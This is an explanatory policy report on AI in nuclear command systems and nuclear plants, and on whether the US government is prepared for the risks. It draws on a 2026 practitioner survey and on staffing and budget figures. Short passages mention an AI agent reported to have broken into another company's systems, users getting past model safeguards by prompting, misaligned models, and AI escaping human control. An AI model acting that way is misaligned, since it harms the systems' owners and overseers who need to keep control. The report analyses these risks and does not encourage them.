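# Are governments prepared for the security risks AI brings to nuclear weapons and nuclear facilities?

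## Where AI has entered nuclear weapons and nuclear facilities

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise need human perception or judgement, such as picking an object out of an image, forecasting when a part will fail or drafting a plan. Armed forces, weapons laboratories and power companies use it, or want to use it, in and around nuclear weapons and nuclear power plants. Some of these uses date from the Cold War, while others arrived with the chatbots of the 2020s. Specialists worry about a few uses, such as giving a computer the authority to launch missiles, though there is no sign that any government is building these with modern AI.

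Nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*). Each runs a nuclear enterprise, meaning the forces, laboratories, factories, networks and suppliers that build, maintain and operate its weapons. Most of what the public knows about AI in these enterprises concerns the United States. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) judged the United States the most open of the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but found that even its official sources did not spell out a nuclear role for AI. US officials have said a little more since, but outsiders mostly have to infer whether and how the other eight countries use AI in their nuclear enterprises.

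### From a sensor to a decision

Much of the concern about AI centres on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to nuclear forces. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, compare US NC3 to a nervous system, though nobody designed it as a single system. It began in the 1950s with a line of fifty-seven radar stations around the Arctic. Engineers then added satellites, aircraft and radio links one programme at a time, and the last big upgrade came in the 1980s. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that NC3 now includes 250 separate systems, and a projection that sustaining and modernising them will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

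NC3 has to meet two competing demands. An order from the president must always get through, whatever the damage, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without such an order.

If a state fires ballistic missiles at the United States, satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines within minutes of liftoff. Once the engines burn out, ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom track the coasting missiles. A system called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment combines the readings. It uses two independent kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, so a fault in one won't necessarily cause a false alarm in both. People still have to judge what the readings mean. Hayes (2026), summarising a released military instruction on missile warning, describes a chain of command for this work, performance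 measures, and procedures for preventing and managing errors.

If the warning stands, the defense secretary and senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, confer with the president over an emergency link. They describe the possible attack, assess it and explain the options, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021). A binder called the Nuclear Decision Handbook, or Black Book, is available for reference. The president may also consult allies if the situation allows, but the president alone decides. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is in charge of nuclear forces, can then send coded orders from its operations centre in Omaha to missile silos, submarines and bombers, with airborne command posts as backup.

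Missiles launched from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) on the command of nuclear forces. To retaliate before the warheads damaged American weapons or the command system, a president would need every step, including launch, to be completed in that time. Analysts estimate that the mechanical and administrative steps would leave the president less than 10 minutes to absorb the information and choose. The 2024 *Defense Primer* repeats this figure.

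The short window for a decision is a worst case, and it exists partly by choice, because submarines at sea could retaliate after an attack had landed. Some analysts outside government have questioned the policy of prompt launch, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) describes critics who argue that a president could take time to consult Congress in less extreme circumstances. But as long as prompt launch remains an option, the short window makes AI attractive. Software that assesses a radar track in seconds gives the president more time to decide, unless checking the software takes up the time saved.

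### Civil plants and the bodies responsible

Power reactors, fuel factories and research reactors have their own rules and vocabulary. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) separates three concerns. Safety means preventing accidents and limiting their harm. Security means preventing theft and deliberate releases of radiation. Safeguards are the checks, mainly accounting for nuclear material, that keep civil technology from being used for weapons. These concerns apply to more than 400 operating reactors worldwide and over 60 under construction.

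Nuclear material needs guarding because it is the hardest part of a bomb to get, as Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment explains in an essay printed with the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Scientists understood even before the first test in 1945 that no single secret would keep other countries from building a bomb. Controls therefore focus on the few materials that can fuel one, mainly highly enriched uranium and plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the material accounts of states without nuclear weapons to verify that none is missing. It also publishes security guidance, but each state protects its own sites. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civil plants and sets their design basis threat, the official description of the attackers a facility must be able to withstand.

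AI has spread through the civilian nuclear sector less secretly than through the military one, but records of its use are not much better. Verma and Williams list AI work on new materials, reactor-core design and the timing of maintenance shutdowns. Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian utility, developed a chatbot called ChatOPG with Microsoft. Researchers are also working on reactors that would run with far fewer operators, or none. Verma and Williams find ordinary office use the hardest to trace, because engineers and students can have a chatbot analyse data or summarise a technical report without leaving any record that it did so. A detail missed in a summary could then be missed in a design or an inspection.

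Responsibility for nuclear AI is scattered. The policymakers concerned are the people with public authority over any part of it: heads of government, defence ministers and commanders, legislators, regulators, and the diplomats who negotiate with other nuclear states. In the United States the main bodies, besides the White House, are these:

- The Department of Defense, which now also uses the name Department of War, buys and runs the delivery systems and most of NC3. Since a review in 2018, STRATCOM has been the single operational commander for NC3. Admiral Richard Correll has led it since December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).
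- The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, looks after the warheads and much of the government's work on nuclear security.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, evaluates AI models. It has no nuclear forces or plants of its own.
- Congress funds the modernisation and writes some of the limits. It also created a council in the defence act for 2014 to oversee the leadership's communications systems.

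The companies that build the most capable models are not on the list. Governments created nuclear weapons and kept control of them, whereas private firms lead AI development and sell mostly to civilian customers.

### What "AI" covers

"Automation and artificial intelligence" have been part of nuclear weapons systems for decades, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) points out. So saying that nuclear systems contain AI is not very informative without specifying the kind of software.

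Rule-based software follows instructions that programmers wrote in advance, such as sounding an alarm when a reading exceeds a set value. According to Saltini, its Cold War uses included the logistics of launch orders, missile targeting and missile guidance. Early-warning systems also had some automation. Such software works well only when its rules cover what happens. Its great advantage is that an engineer can find the rule that caused a failure.

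Machine learning replaces written rules with patterns that the software finds in examples. A narrow system does one job, such as sorting radar tracks into missiles and everything else. Its performance depends on its examples, and militaries have observed thousands of test launches but no large nuclear attack. A system may score very well on test launches, but a real attack could still differ from anything in its examples.

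Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn from enormous quantities of text and can do many tasks they weren't individually trained for. They can also state falsehoods fluently, a fault known as hallucination, and their developers can only partly explain how they produce a given answer. Saltini adds that they create new openings for hackers and may be misaligned, meaning that they may pursue something other than what their users intended. An officer with only a few minutes can't easily check such a model's advice.

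Agents are AI systems, now usually built on language models, that plan and carry out a series of steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. A person may catch an error in a chatbot's answer before it has any effect, but an agent may already have changed a file or sent a message by the time anyone looks. Frontier AI means the strongest language models and agents at any given time.

Decision-support software, which summarises information, ranks options or gives advice while a person decides, also varies widely. One product with this label might be a database with a search box, while another might be a model that proposes a course of action. According to *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), such tools draw recommendations from large volumes of data, and frontier AI is likely to make them faster and more autonomous.

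### Eight nuclear functions, and how far AI has got in each

The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded by atomic scientists in 1945, sorts the possible uses of AI into eight functions. The list came out of a February 2026 roundtable and extends the Pentagon's five NC3 functions. The last column below gives the public evidence on each.

| Function | What AI could do | State of the public evidence |
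|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Speed up simulations of explosions, ageing and safety | Computer simulation long established; AI a natural extension |
| Situation monitoring | Combine sensor and intelligence data, including early warning | Automation in use; machine learning in development |
| Decision-making | Support conferences and advise leaders | Decision support planned; no confirmed AI adviser to a president |
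| Planning | Draft and check war plans and targeting | Machine learning in use on satellite images; the rest mostly prospective |
| Communications | Route messages and restore broken links | Work on cyber defence under way; routing prospective |
| Diagnostics and maintenance | Monitor equipment and predict faults | Planned for land-based missiles |
| Force management | Help with training, logistics and deployment | Proposed, with little public detail |
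| Force direction | Anything from managing links to launching weapons | Launch by AI only feared; a semi-automated Soviet precedent |

The most firmly confirmed use of AI is in processing satellite images, one step removed from the weapons themselves. Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a former official on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, writes in a second essay for the Federation of American Scientists that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency does much of its initial image processing with machine learning because there are too many images for people to review. Those images underlie much American targeting, both nuclear and conventional, so AI became part of nuclear planning without anyone having to decide to put it there. Long also writes that the processing of infrared and radar data for early warning is already highly automated, though that automation may not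 involve machine learning.

The clearest example of AI within NC3 itself is defensive. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) mentions progress on using AI in NC3 cybersecurity. It also says the Pentagon is giving nuclear applications lower priority than intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published three months later, sounds more urgent. It says AI is already moving into uses across the nuclear enterprise, from intelligence to targeting and decision support, but its examples come from conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran. The two accounts are compatible if most of the AI near nuclear weapons arrives through general military systems, which seems the most likely reading.

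Experience in conventional forces shows how fast such a system can spread. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a demonstration in which 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. No public source shows Maven being used to choose nuclear targets, but the commanders who would advise a president in a nuclear crisis may by then have used such tools for years.

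The US military plans to use more AI in early warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections an analyst might miss. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues from contracts and official statements that AI is also entering "left of launch" work, in which a military tries to predict an enemy's missile launch and stop it beforehand. Contracts show intent and funding, but they are weaker evidence of what a system does once it is running, or whether it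 runs at all.

To help maintain its Minuteman III missiles, the US Air Force wants a single AI interface for missile data now spread across 60 disconnected systems, TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* reported in August 2026. The missiles may have to serve until they are 66 years old, or even 80. Long sees similar low-risk uses for AI in force management, such as keeping cryptographic keys and software up to date, and thinks it might help prevent errors like those the Air Force made in handling nuclear weapons in 2007.

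General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor at STRATCOM, said the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person must take or approve the decision. Correll told a symposium in Omaha in August 2026 that the Pentagon was integrating AI while it modernised NC3 and all three parts of the nuclear force, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. Neither of them identified an AI product that a president uses to make decisions. Long shows how one could be introduced in small steps. The Black Book could be put on a tablet and linked to databases. The software could then offer what the president seems to be looking for but hasn't asked for, and later recommend courses of action with their pros and cons. Each step sounds reasonable, and there is no obvious point at which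 the reference book becomes an adviser, but Long thinks each step probably adds risk.

Unlike the other nuclear uses of AI, weapons research is limited by a lack of data. Long argues that AI could speed up warhead design, but only for states with extensive records from past nuclear tests. The United States would benefit most, and Russia, Britain and France could also gain. China has the computing power but has conducted fewer tests, so its position could change quickly if it obtained more test data or resumed full-scale testing.

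Popular fear centres on force direction, the issuing of orders to use weapons or to stop. The Soviet Union partly automated this with Perimetr, a system that, once someone had switched it on and certain conditions were met, would enable a launch with no further action by the leadership. It followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. According to Long, the reasons for building it were political. Soviet leaders had neither a clear line of succession nor enough trust in their officers to delegate the decision. A ruler with the same problems today might be tempted by an AI that imitates their own judgement. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest another motive, that automating nuclear use could make a state's threats more effective. No public evidence shows a government handing launch decisions to modern AI, though secrecy limits how reassuring that is.

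### Four routes to harm

AI can endanger nuclear security by four routes, and the remedies for one do little about the others.

AI can cause failures in nuclear systems even without an attack. A government or plant operator may install a tool that makes errors or that its users trust too much. In early warning, the result might be a false alarm, or an alarm that staff accept because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without enough independent checking. For power plants, Verma and Williams worry about unexpected kinds of breakdown and about operators and regulators slowly losing the skill to notice them.

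An adversary can use AI in a cyber attack to find or exploit weaknesses in nuclear networks. Cortino and Murphy fear that such an attack could disrupt orders or sensor data, which would confuse commanders and slow their reactions. They also warn that an intrusion that only harasses one part of NC3 could be mistaken for an attack on American capabilities, and possibly blamed on the wrong country. The targeted network may also contain AI tools that defenders installed to process data, and an intruder could tamper with those too.

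Misuse means using an AI model to help steal nuclear material, sabotage a facility or build a weapon. It doesn't require access to a government network. The risk depends on uplift, the extra ability the model gives people beyond what they could get from books, websites or colleagues. Participants at the Federation's roundtable noted that a far wider range of people can obtain an AI system than fissile material, and that users sometimes get past models' safeguards through prompting. Anyone building a weapon would still have to obtain the fissile material.

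False information can do damage even when every nuclear system works as designed. A fabricated video of a leader announcing a strike, or a large number of fake reports about troop movements, could change how officials read an ambiguous warning. Cortino and Murphy list AI-enabled deception among the disruptions that American NC3 has to withstand, along with cyber attacks and the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. The Nuclear Threat Initiative cites a September 2026 report in which the AI company Anthropic described state and non-state actors trying to use advanced AI for influence operations as well as cyber and military work. A forgery wouldn't have to fool anyone for long, because in the worst case the president has less than 10 minutes to decide.

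## What preparedness means and how practitioners rate it

A government is prepared for a risk when it can foresee the harm, prevent most of it and limit the rest. CNAS (2025), a Washington defence think tank, similarly says the federal government must be able to anticipate and manage the effects of advanced AI models on national security. For nuclear weapons and nuclear plants, that ability has six parts.

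| Test | A government passes if |
|---|---|
| Understanding | the officials in charge know where AI sits in their systems, how it can fail and what attackers can do with it |
| Staff | it employs people who can judge an AI company's claims without the company's help |
| Rules | it has binding limits on what AI may do, and someone enforces them |
| Testing | it can find out how a system fails before the system enters service |
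| Response | a designated body can notice that something has gone wrong, stop it and decide what happens next |
| Communication | it can reach a rival quickly in a crisis, and both sides know how to read the message |

The six parts of preparedness depend on one another. Without expert staff, a government can't run serious tests, and without tests it can't tell whether a contractor has met a rule that nuclear software must be reliable. The number of parts a state passes is therefore a poor measure of how prepared it is. A state also controls communication only partly, because its rival has to answer.

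### Awareness and policy fall short of preparedness

Officials can know about a risk for years before they can do anything about it. In late fiscal year 2025, the Office of International Nuclear Security, the part of NNSA that helps other countries protect nuclear material, set up an AI task force. According to the national laboratory PNNL (2026), the task force asked 15 laboratory experts what role the office should take in researching, evaluating or using AI. The question was sensible, but an office still asking it is aware of AI without yet being prepared for it.

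A written policy goes a step further, but it can still leave most of the danger in place. US policy keeps the decision to launch nuclear weapons away from AI. But AI is entering the sensing, warning and advice on which that decision rests, as Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and Philip Reiner, who runs the Institute for Security and Technology, point out in their foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026). A commander could pass on a false alarm from software that nobody tested properly, and the president could order a launch, without anyone violating the policy.

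### Who answered the survey

That survey is the fullest public evidence of how American practitioners rate their own government. The Institute for Security and Technology sent out 350 invitations and received 111 completed questionnaires between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% work or have worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They include former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council. Among those with government experience, 47% had served in the Department of Defense and 13% in the Department of Energy or its national laboratories. The questionnaire had more than 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes. Most respondents completed it online, but 16 answered in an interview. The institute offered each respondent $150.

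The institute found respondents through professional networks and then through referrals from those it had already reached. This is a convenience sample, so the percentages describe only these 111 people, and nobody can calculate how much officials in general would differ. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect that the sample overrepresents people who see AI as an important policy issue, and 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some way. Such people are the most likely to think the rest of the government is behind, though they are also in a good position to know. All 111 were based in the United States, so their answers can't be extended to Russia, China or any other nuclear state.

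The Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey and was a partner in the project, campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The Institute for Security and Technology wrote the questions with input from the Forecasting Research Institute, but a sponsor's interests can still influence which subjects a questionnaire focuses on. Respondents also all saw the answer options in the same order, which can favour those near the top.

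The survey closed just before OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had broken into another company's systems. Lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili pointed this out at the launch event, and she believes that this and the similar incidents that followed would have influenced the results (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). They would probably have lowered confidence in human control, which was not high to begin with.

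A few months earlier, on 10 February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists held a roundtable in Washington. More than 60 people from government, think tanks, universities, industry and philanthropy discussed what AI policy could learn from the nuclear age and whether AI might reduce nuclear risks. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, and Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, gave their views. The published summary covers the main points of the discussion but doesn't count how many participants held each view, so it is more useful for understanding why people worry than for estimating how many do. It is also not fully independent of the survey, because the Future of Life Institute paid for both.

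### Understanding and staff

The survey asked people to describe, in their own words, the biggest gap in how the national security community understands AI. The most common complaint was that the community moves too slowly. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one person wrote. Others said that colleagues were only now starting conversations specialists had held years earlier, and that plans did not account for AI agents.

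Some respondents thought leaders overestimate what today's models can do and underestimate how hard it is to fit them into military equipment, but also miss how quickly the models improve. An official who overrates AI may install a warning tool that doesn't work, while one who underrates it will be late to defend a network against it.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues used language models to help identify themes in more than a thousand written answers, then read the answers in full to check the result. They give counts for only some themes. The comments are good evidence that experienced people hold these views, but weaker evidence of how common those views are.

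Respondents also frequently complained of a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials", which they said left the government dependent on the companies selling AI. Several saw this as a political risk, because officials who can't check a company's claims may write policy that suits the company. One respondent described AI firms that promise everything while their models "fail drastically" in national security settings.

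Participants at the Federation's roundtable thought that policymakers often don't know the abilities and limits of current models well enough to write precise rules, and that the people who build the models often don't know enough about nuclear operations, command arrangements or crisis decisions to foresee how their systems would behave there. Several speakers called this a translation problem between communities that lack a common language and have different incentives. If they are right, hiring engineers into government would not be enough. Someone would also have to teach AI developers how a missile-warning conference works, and much of that is secret.

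The Institute for Security and Technology saw something similar in a crisis exercise that brought together leaders of AI companies and former senior officials. According to the institute's *annual report 2025*, the industry leaders kept looking to the officials to use powerful AI tools and act decisively. The officials replied that industry had the experts, and that the tools were unfamiliar and untrustworthy. This is one anecdote from the institute's account of its own work, but it shows how well-informed people can fail to act.

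Some practitioners want to close the gap themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026) reports that more than 100 people applied for the 26 places on a new AI course for mid-career security staff. The institute runs both this course and the survey that documents the gap, which is a reason to look for evidence from other sources, such as staffing figures.

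### Too slow, or too fearful?

Survey respondents were given a list of gaps in the country's defences against AI threats: 59% chose speed of response, 48% chose legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38% chose coordination between government and companies. All three are institutional weaknesses that better software alone wouldn't fix. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a defence-planning paper co-written by a guest scientist at Los Alamos, similarly argues that the country is not prepared to respond as quickly and flexibly as the pace of change in AI demands.

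One panellist at the roundtable argued, however, that delay can help to calm a nuclear crisis, because diplomatic messages and other human channels give each side time to hold back. A government needs to be quick to patch a network or withdraw a faulty tool, but it can do so without rushing a decision on whether to retaliate. A general push for speed becomes a problem when it extends to decisions about retaliation. In the survey, 62% of respondents put AI pushing military operations beyond the pace of human command among their top three military concerns, more than chose any other risk.

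Some respondents thought the government was too cautious. One wrote that leaders had "focused too much on the risk" and that this limited innovation. Another blamed "a culture that confuses caution with control". In roughly a quarter of the written answers about what holds back military AI, respondents cited slow, outdated purchasing. On whether AI development in general should favour speed or safety, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed.

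So when respondents agree that the government is behind, some may mean that it is slow to control AI and others that it is slow to adopt it. The second group has a serious point, since a state is less safe if it refuses a tool that would have caught an intruder or a failing missile part. This argument is strongest for cyber defence and maintenance, where people can usually find and repair a mistake, and much weaker for advice to a president who has a few minutes to decide.

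### Human control, testing and response

Respondents agreed most strongly about human control of nuclear weapons. From a list of possible red lines, 96% chose requiring humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% chose barring AI from controlling NC3 autonomously. Fewer chose bans on AI starting military actions that could escalate (70%) and on lethal weapons acting without human authorisation (56%). Respondents were asked which red lines they would propose, so the few who left out the nuclear items didn't necessarily object to them.

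The same people were much less sure that humans could regain control after losing it. Among the 42 who answered the optional section on cybersecurity, nobody was highly confident that operators could recover an AI system that had gone beyond its intended scope. Some 28% were somewhat confident, 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible, and 48% said it would depend entirely on how the system was built. That last answer is reasonable, but it means that buyers who can't examine how a system was built would have to rely on testing to learn whether operators could recover it.

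Respondents also found testing inadequate. They described years of under-investment, no independent evaluation and no reliable way to measure the strongest models. The government's inability to verify AI companies' claims about their products was one of the survey's key findings, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication. Taken literally, the complaint goes too far, because CAISI does evaluate AI models. It is more convincing when applied to particular military uses, where a good score on a general test may be a poor guide to how well a model will do the job. Participants at the roundtable called models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, and doubted that ordinary software-buying procedures could account for this.

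Respondents nevertheless had more confidence in testing than in any other remedy. In the detailed results, 74% rated model testing and evaluation as effective or highly effective against catastrophic AI risks. An earlier summary in the same document gives 79%. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't explain the difference, but testing ranks first with either figure.

On response, several people said that no threshold or procedure exists for turning a warning sign into a decision. They were thinking mainly of AI escaping human control in general, more than of an accident in a nuclear system. Asked whether reliable warning signs would precede an AI with human-level abilities across all fields, 39% were confident, 39% were sceptical and only 5% were very confident.

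The survey's most quoted figure on control is respondents' median estimate of a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 15% to 75%. The survey's press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), reports this as 33% of respondents expecting it to happen, which is a different claim. Someone who puts the chance at one in three thinks it probably won't happen, but may still find the risk intolerable.

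### Forty-two answers on nuclear weapons

The section on nuclear weapons was optional, and 42 people answered it. The press release describes them as experts on nuclear weapons and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The survey's own description, "mostly defense and CBRN experts", fits the numbers better. Only about 15% of the survey's respondents, at most 17 people, listed CBRN among their specialities. Others may know nuclear operations well from careers in defence or command and control, but the 42 are not all nuclear specialists. Even if they had been a random sample, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 15 percentage points.

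| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is it good to integrate current and near-term AI into NC3? | 29% very concerned, 21% somewhat concerned, 29% neutral or mixed, 21% positive |
| Which risks belong in the top three? | Erroneous or ambiguous AI recommendations 62%; automation bias under time pressure 62%; limited transparency 52% |
| Will AI affect deterrence or strategic stability? | 76% yes; 12% expect no significant change |
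| Could competition over AI in NC3 intensify an arms race? | 72% at least moderately concerned |
| How should arms control deal with AI in nuclear systems? | Confidence-building measures 72%; red lines on specific uses 62%; AI to help verify treaties 59%; informal norms alone 26%; leave AI out 5% |

On the first question, half the group (about 21 people) thought the risks outweighed the benefits. This shows wariness about AI in NC3, but not a consensus against it.

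Across the full sample, 72% of respondents named misuse by adversaries as a leading AI threat to national security. The smaller group that answered the section on nuclear systems worried most about mistakes by their own side's software and about officers who believe it. In written comments, they were more afraid of a false or misread warning speeding up a crisis, or of a launch based on bad data, than of a deliberate attack. Some worried that a weaker nuclear state, afraid of losing its weapons in a first strike, might build an automatic retaliation system that malfunctions. Few cybersecurity specialists seem to have answered this section, so the responses may understate the danger from hackers.

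Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the top risk as faulty AI-assisted warning in one place and faulty AI recommendations in another. Warning tools are used to assess whether missiles are coming, which is a different function from recommending a response. Austin Long is wary of an AI adviser to the president, but he thinks AI would add only modestly to the danger of false alarms because the existing semi-automated warning system can raise them too.

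Several respondents could imagine trusting software whose reasoning an engineer can trace, but ruled out language models. One objected that these models don't base their answers on evidence, so staff "have to check EVERYTHING they put out". Most respondents wanted AI to be used selectively, starting with low-risk functions and only after testing. A minority urged the national laboratories to build up their AI capability across all their activities.

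The questionnaire also asked how prepared the US government is to manage AI in nuclear systems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues present the answers in an appendix under the heading "Almost no one thinks the government is prepared". The respondents have long experience of government, but there were only a few dozen of them, and their answers don't show which part of preparedness they found missing. A respondent who thinks the Pentagon lacks engineers could have given the same answer as one who thinks Washington lacks a working communication line to Beijing.

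In the full sample, 54% of respondents thought AI would raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, while 7% thought it would lower it. Although 61% favoured arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, respondents rated international coordination as the least effective remedy for catastrophic AI risk. The confidence-building measures that the nuclear group preferred may be more feasible, because two governments can tell each other where they use AI in NC3 without first agreeing on a treaty or inspections. Roundtable participants similarly doubted that anyone could build an equivalent of the nuclear non-proliferation regime for AI, but thought voluntary commitments, exchanges with allies and regular meetings of experts were plausible places to start.

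## Expertise in government and reliance on AI companies

Staffing and budget figures can only partly test the complaint in the survey that senior officials lack technical expertise, because nobody appears to have counted the US officials who understand both AI and nuclear operations. O'Brien, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed practitioners for *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and two partner organisations. They learned that the government has no comprehensive database of AI security specialists with clearances, and that agencies often don't know what skills other agencies have. Outsiders can still see how many people and how much money the main bodies have, and how both have changed since January 2025.

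### NNSA has more money and fewer people

On 13 February 2025, NNSA fired about 300 employees as part of wider federal layoffs, and the administration was soon rushing to rehire many of them (Flatoff, 2025, *NNSA Workers Fired, Rehired*). E&E News' *DOE fires and then rehires nuclear staff* reports that the first round included more than 300 people and that NNSA's acting head, Teresa Robbins, rescinded many of the firings in a Friday-night memo. The Energy Department said the dismissals involved probationary employees in "primarily administrative and clerical roles". Democrats and some current and former employees disputed the department's count, so it is uncertain how many people permanently lost their jobs.

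More than 130 other employees had already left through a deferred resignation programme, according to Press Enterprise's *Understaffed nuke agency hit by DOGE and safety worries*. NNSA called the reductions "manageable" and kept a hiring freeze, with exceptions for some critical posts. None of these accounts mentions AI specialists among the people who left, but probationary employees are mostly recent hires, and agencies usually gain new skills by hiring.

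The Department of Energy's *Federal Salaries and Expenses*, part of its budget request for fiscal year 2027, gives the official staffing figures:

| Federal posts (full-time equivalents) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA total | 1,967 | 1,846 | 1,992 |
| Headquarters | 1,375 | 1,283 | 1,391 |
| Field offices for Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories | 244 | 219 | 231 |

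These are budgeted posts, so actual staffing may differ, and they exclude staff who transport warheads or work on naval reactors. The total fell by 121, or about 6%, in 2026. The 2027 request would more than reverse the cut, but the department wants the extra people for nuclear modernisation and doesn't mention AI skills. The department also requests about $3 million for training, or about $1,500 per post, and the courses it names cover technical qualifications, supervision and leadership.

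NNSA was also short of staff before 2025. In May 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that NNSA planned to have about 200 fewer posts than it had estimated in a 2020 study that it needed.

Money is less of a problem, at least for weapons. NNSA has $25.40 billion for 2026 and requested $32.80 billion for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). A House committee's bill would provide $27.07 billion. The request raises spending on warheads and related work by 35%, including a 36% increase for information technology and cybersecurity. It cuts the main nonproliferation programmes by 10%, including a 26% cut to the international nuclear security programme. NNSA explains the larger cut by saying the programme can keep using extra money it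 received for 2026.

Staffing is also shrinking on the civil side. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requested 2,606 full-time equivalent staff for 2027, 196 fewer than in 2026. It would have fewer people to assess AI in power plants while operators are proposing more of it.

### CAISI has AI experts but little money or authority

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI evaluator, had just over 20 staff in late 2025, according to O'Brien and colleagues. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that Congress has given CAISI $10 million in each of the past three fiscal years. NNSA spends $10 million in about three and a half hours. A loan from a federal technology fund brings CAISI's funding for 2026 to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

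Few people in Washington question the quality of CAISI's staff. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led model alignment work at OpenAI. But its leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has been acting director since.

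CAISI has also changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials said the centre's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

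The same article slightly overstates the change when it says that the centre has stopped publishing its research. According to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026. The centre still issues guidance, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on its draft about how to measure uplift. But a nuclear agency that wants an independent opinion of a particular model now has less published material to consult.

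CAISI's mandate also has little to do with nuclear weapons. NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* gives it the lead on unclassified evaluations of risks "such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" leave room for nuclear risks, and the centre is meant to coordinate with the Defense and Energy departments. But its mandate doesn't require it to develop expertise in how missile-warning centres work.

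Congress may establish CAISI in law. The House science committee approved a bill to do so in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, told a hearing in July that the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million.

### The Pentagon, the State Department and Congress

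The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office exists to speed up the department's adoption of AI. By late 2025 it had lost several senior leaders and moved down a level, according to O'Brien and colleagues. It now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary of defense. O'Brien and colleagues give no staff or budget figure for the office. In 2023 GAO found that the Pentagon had serious trouble identifying its AI workforce, so even the Pentagon may not have a reliable count of AI experts in nuclear posts.

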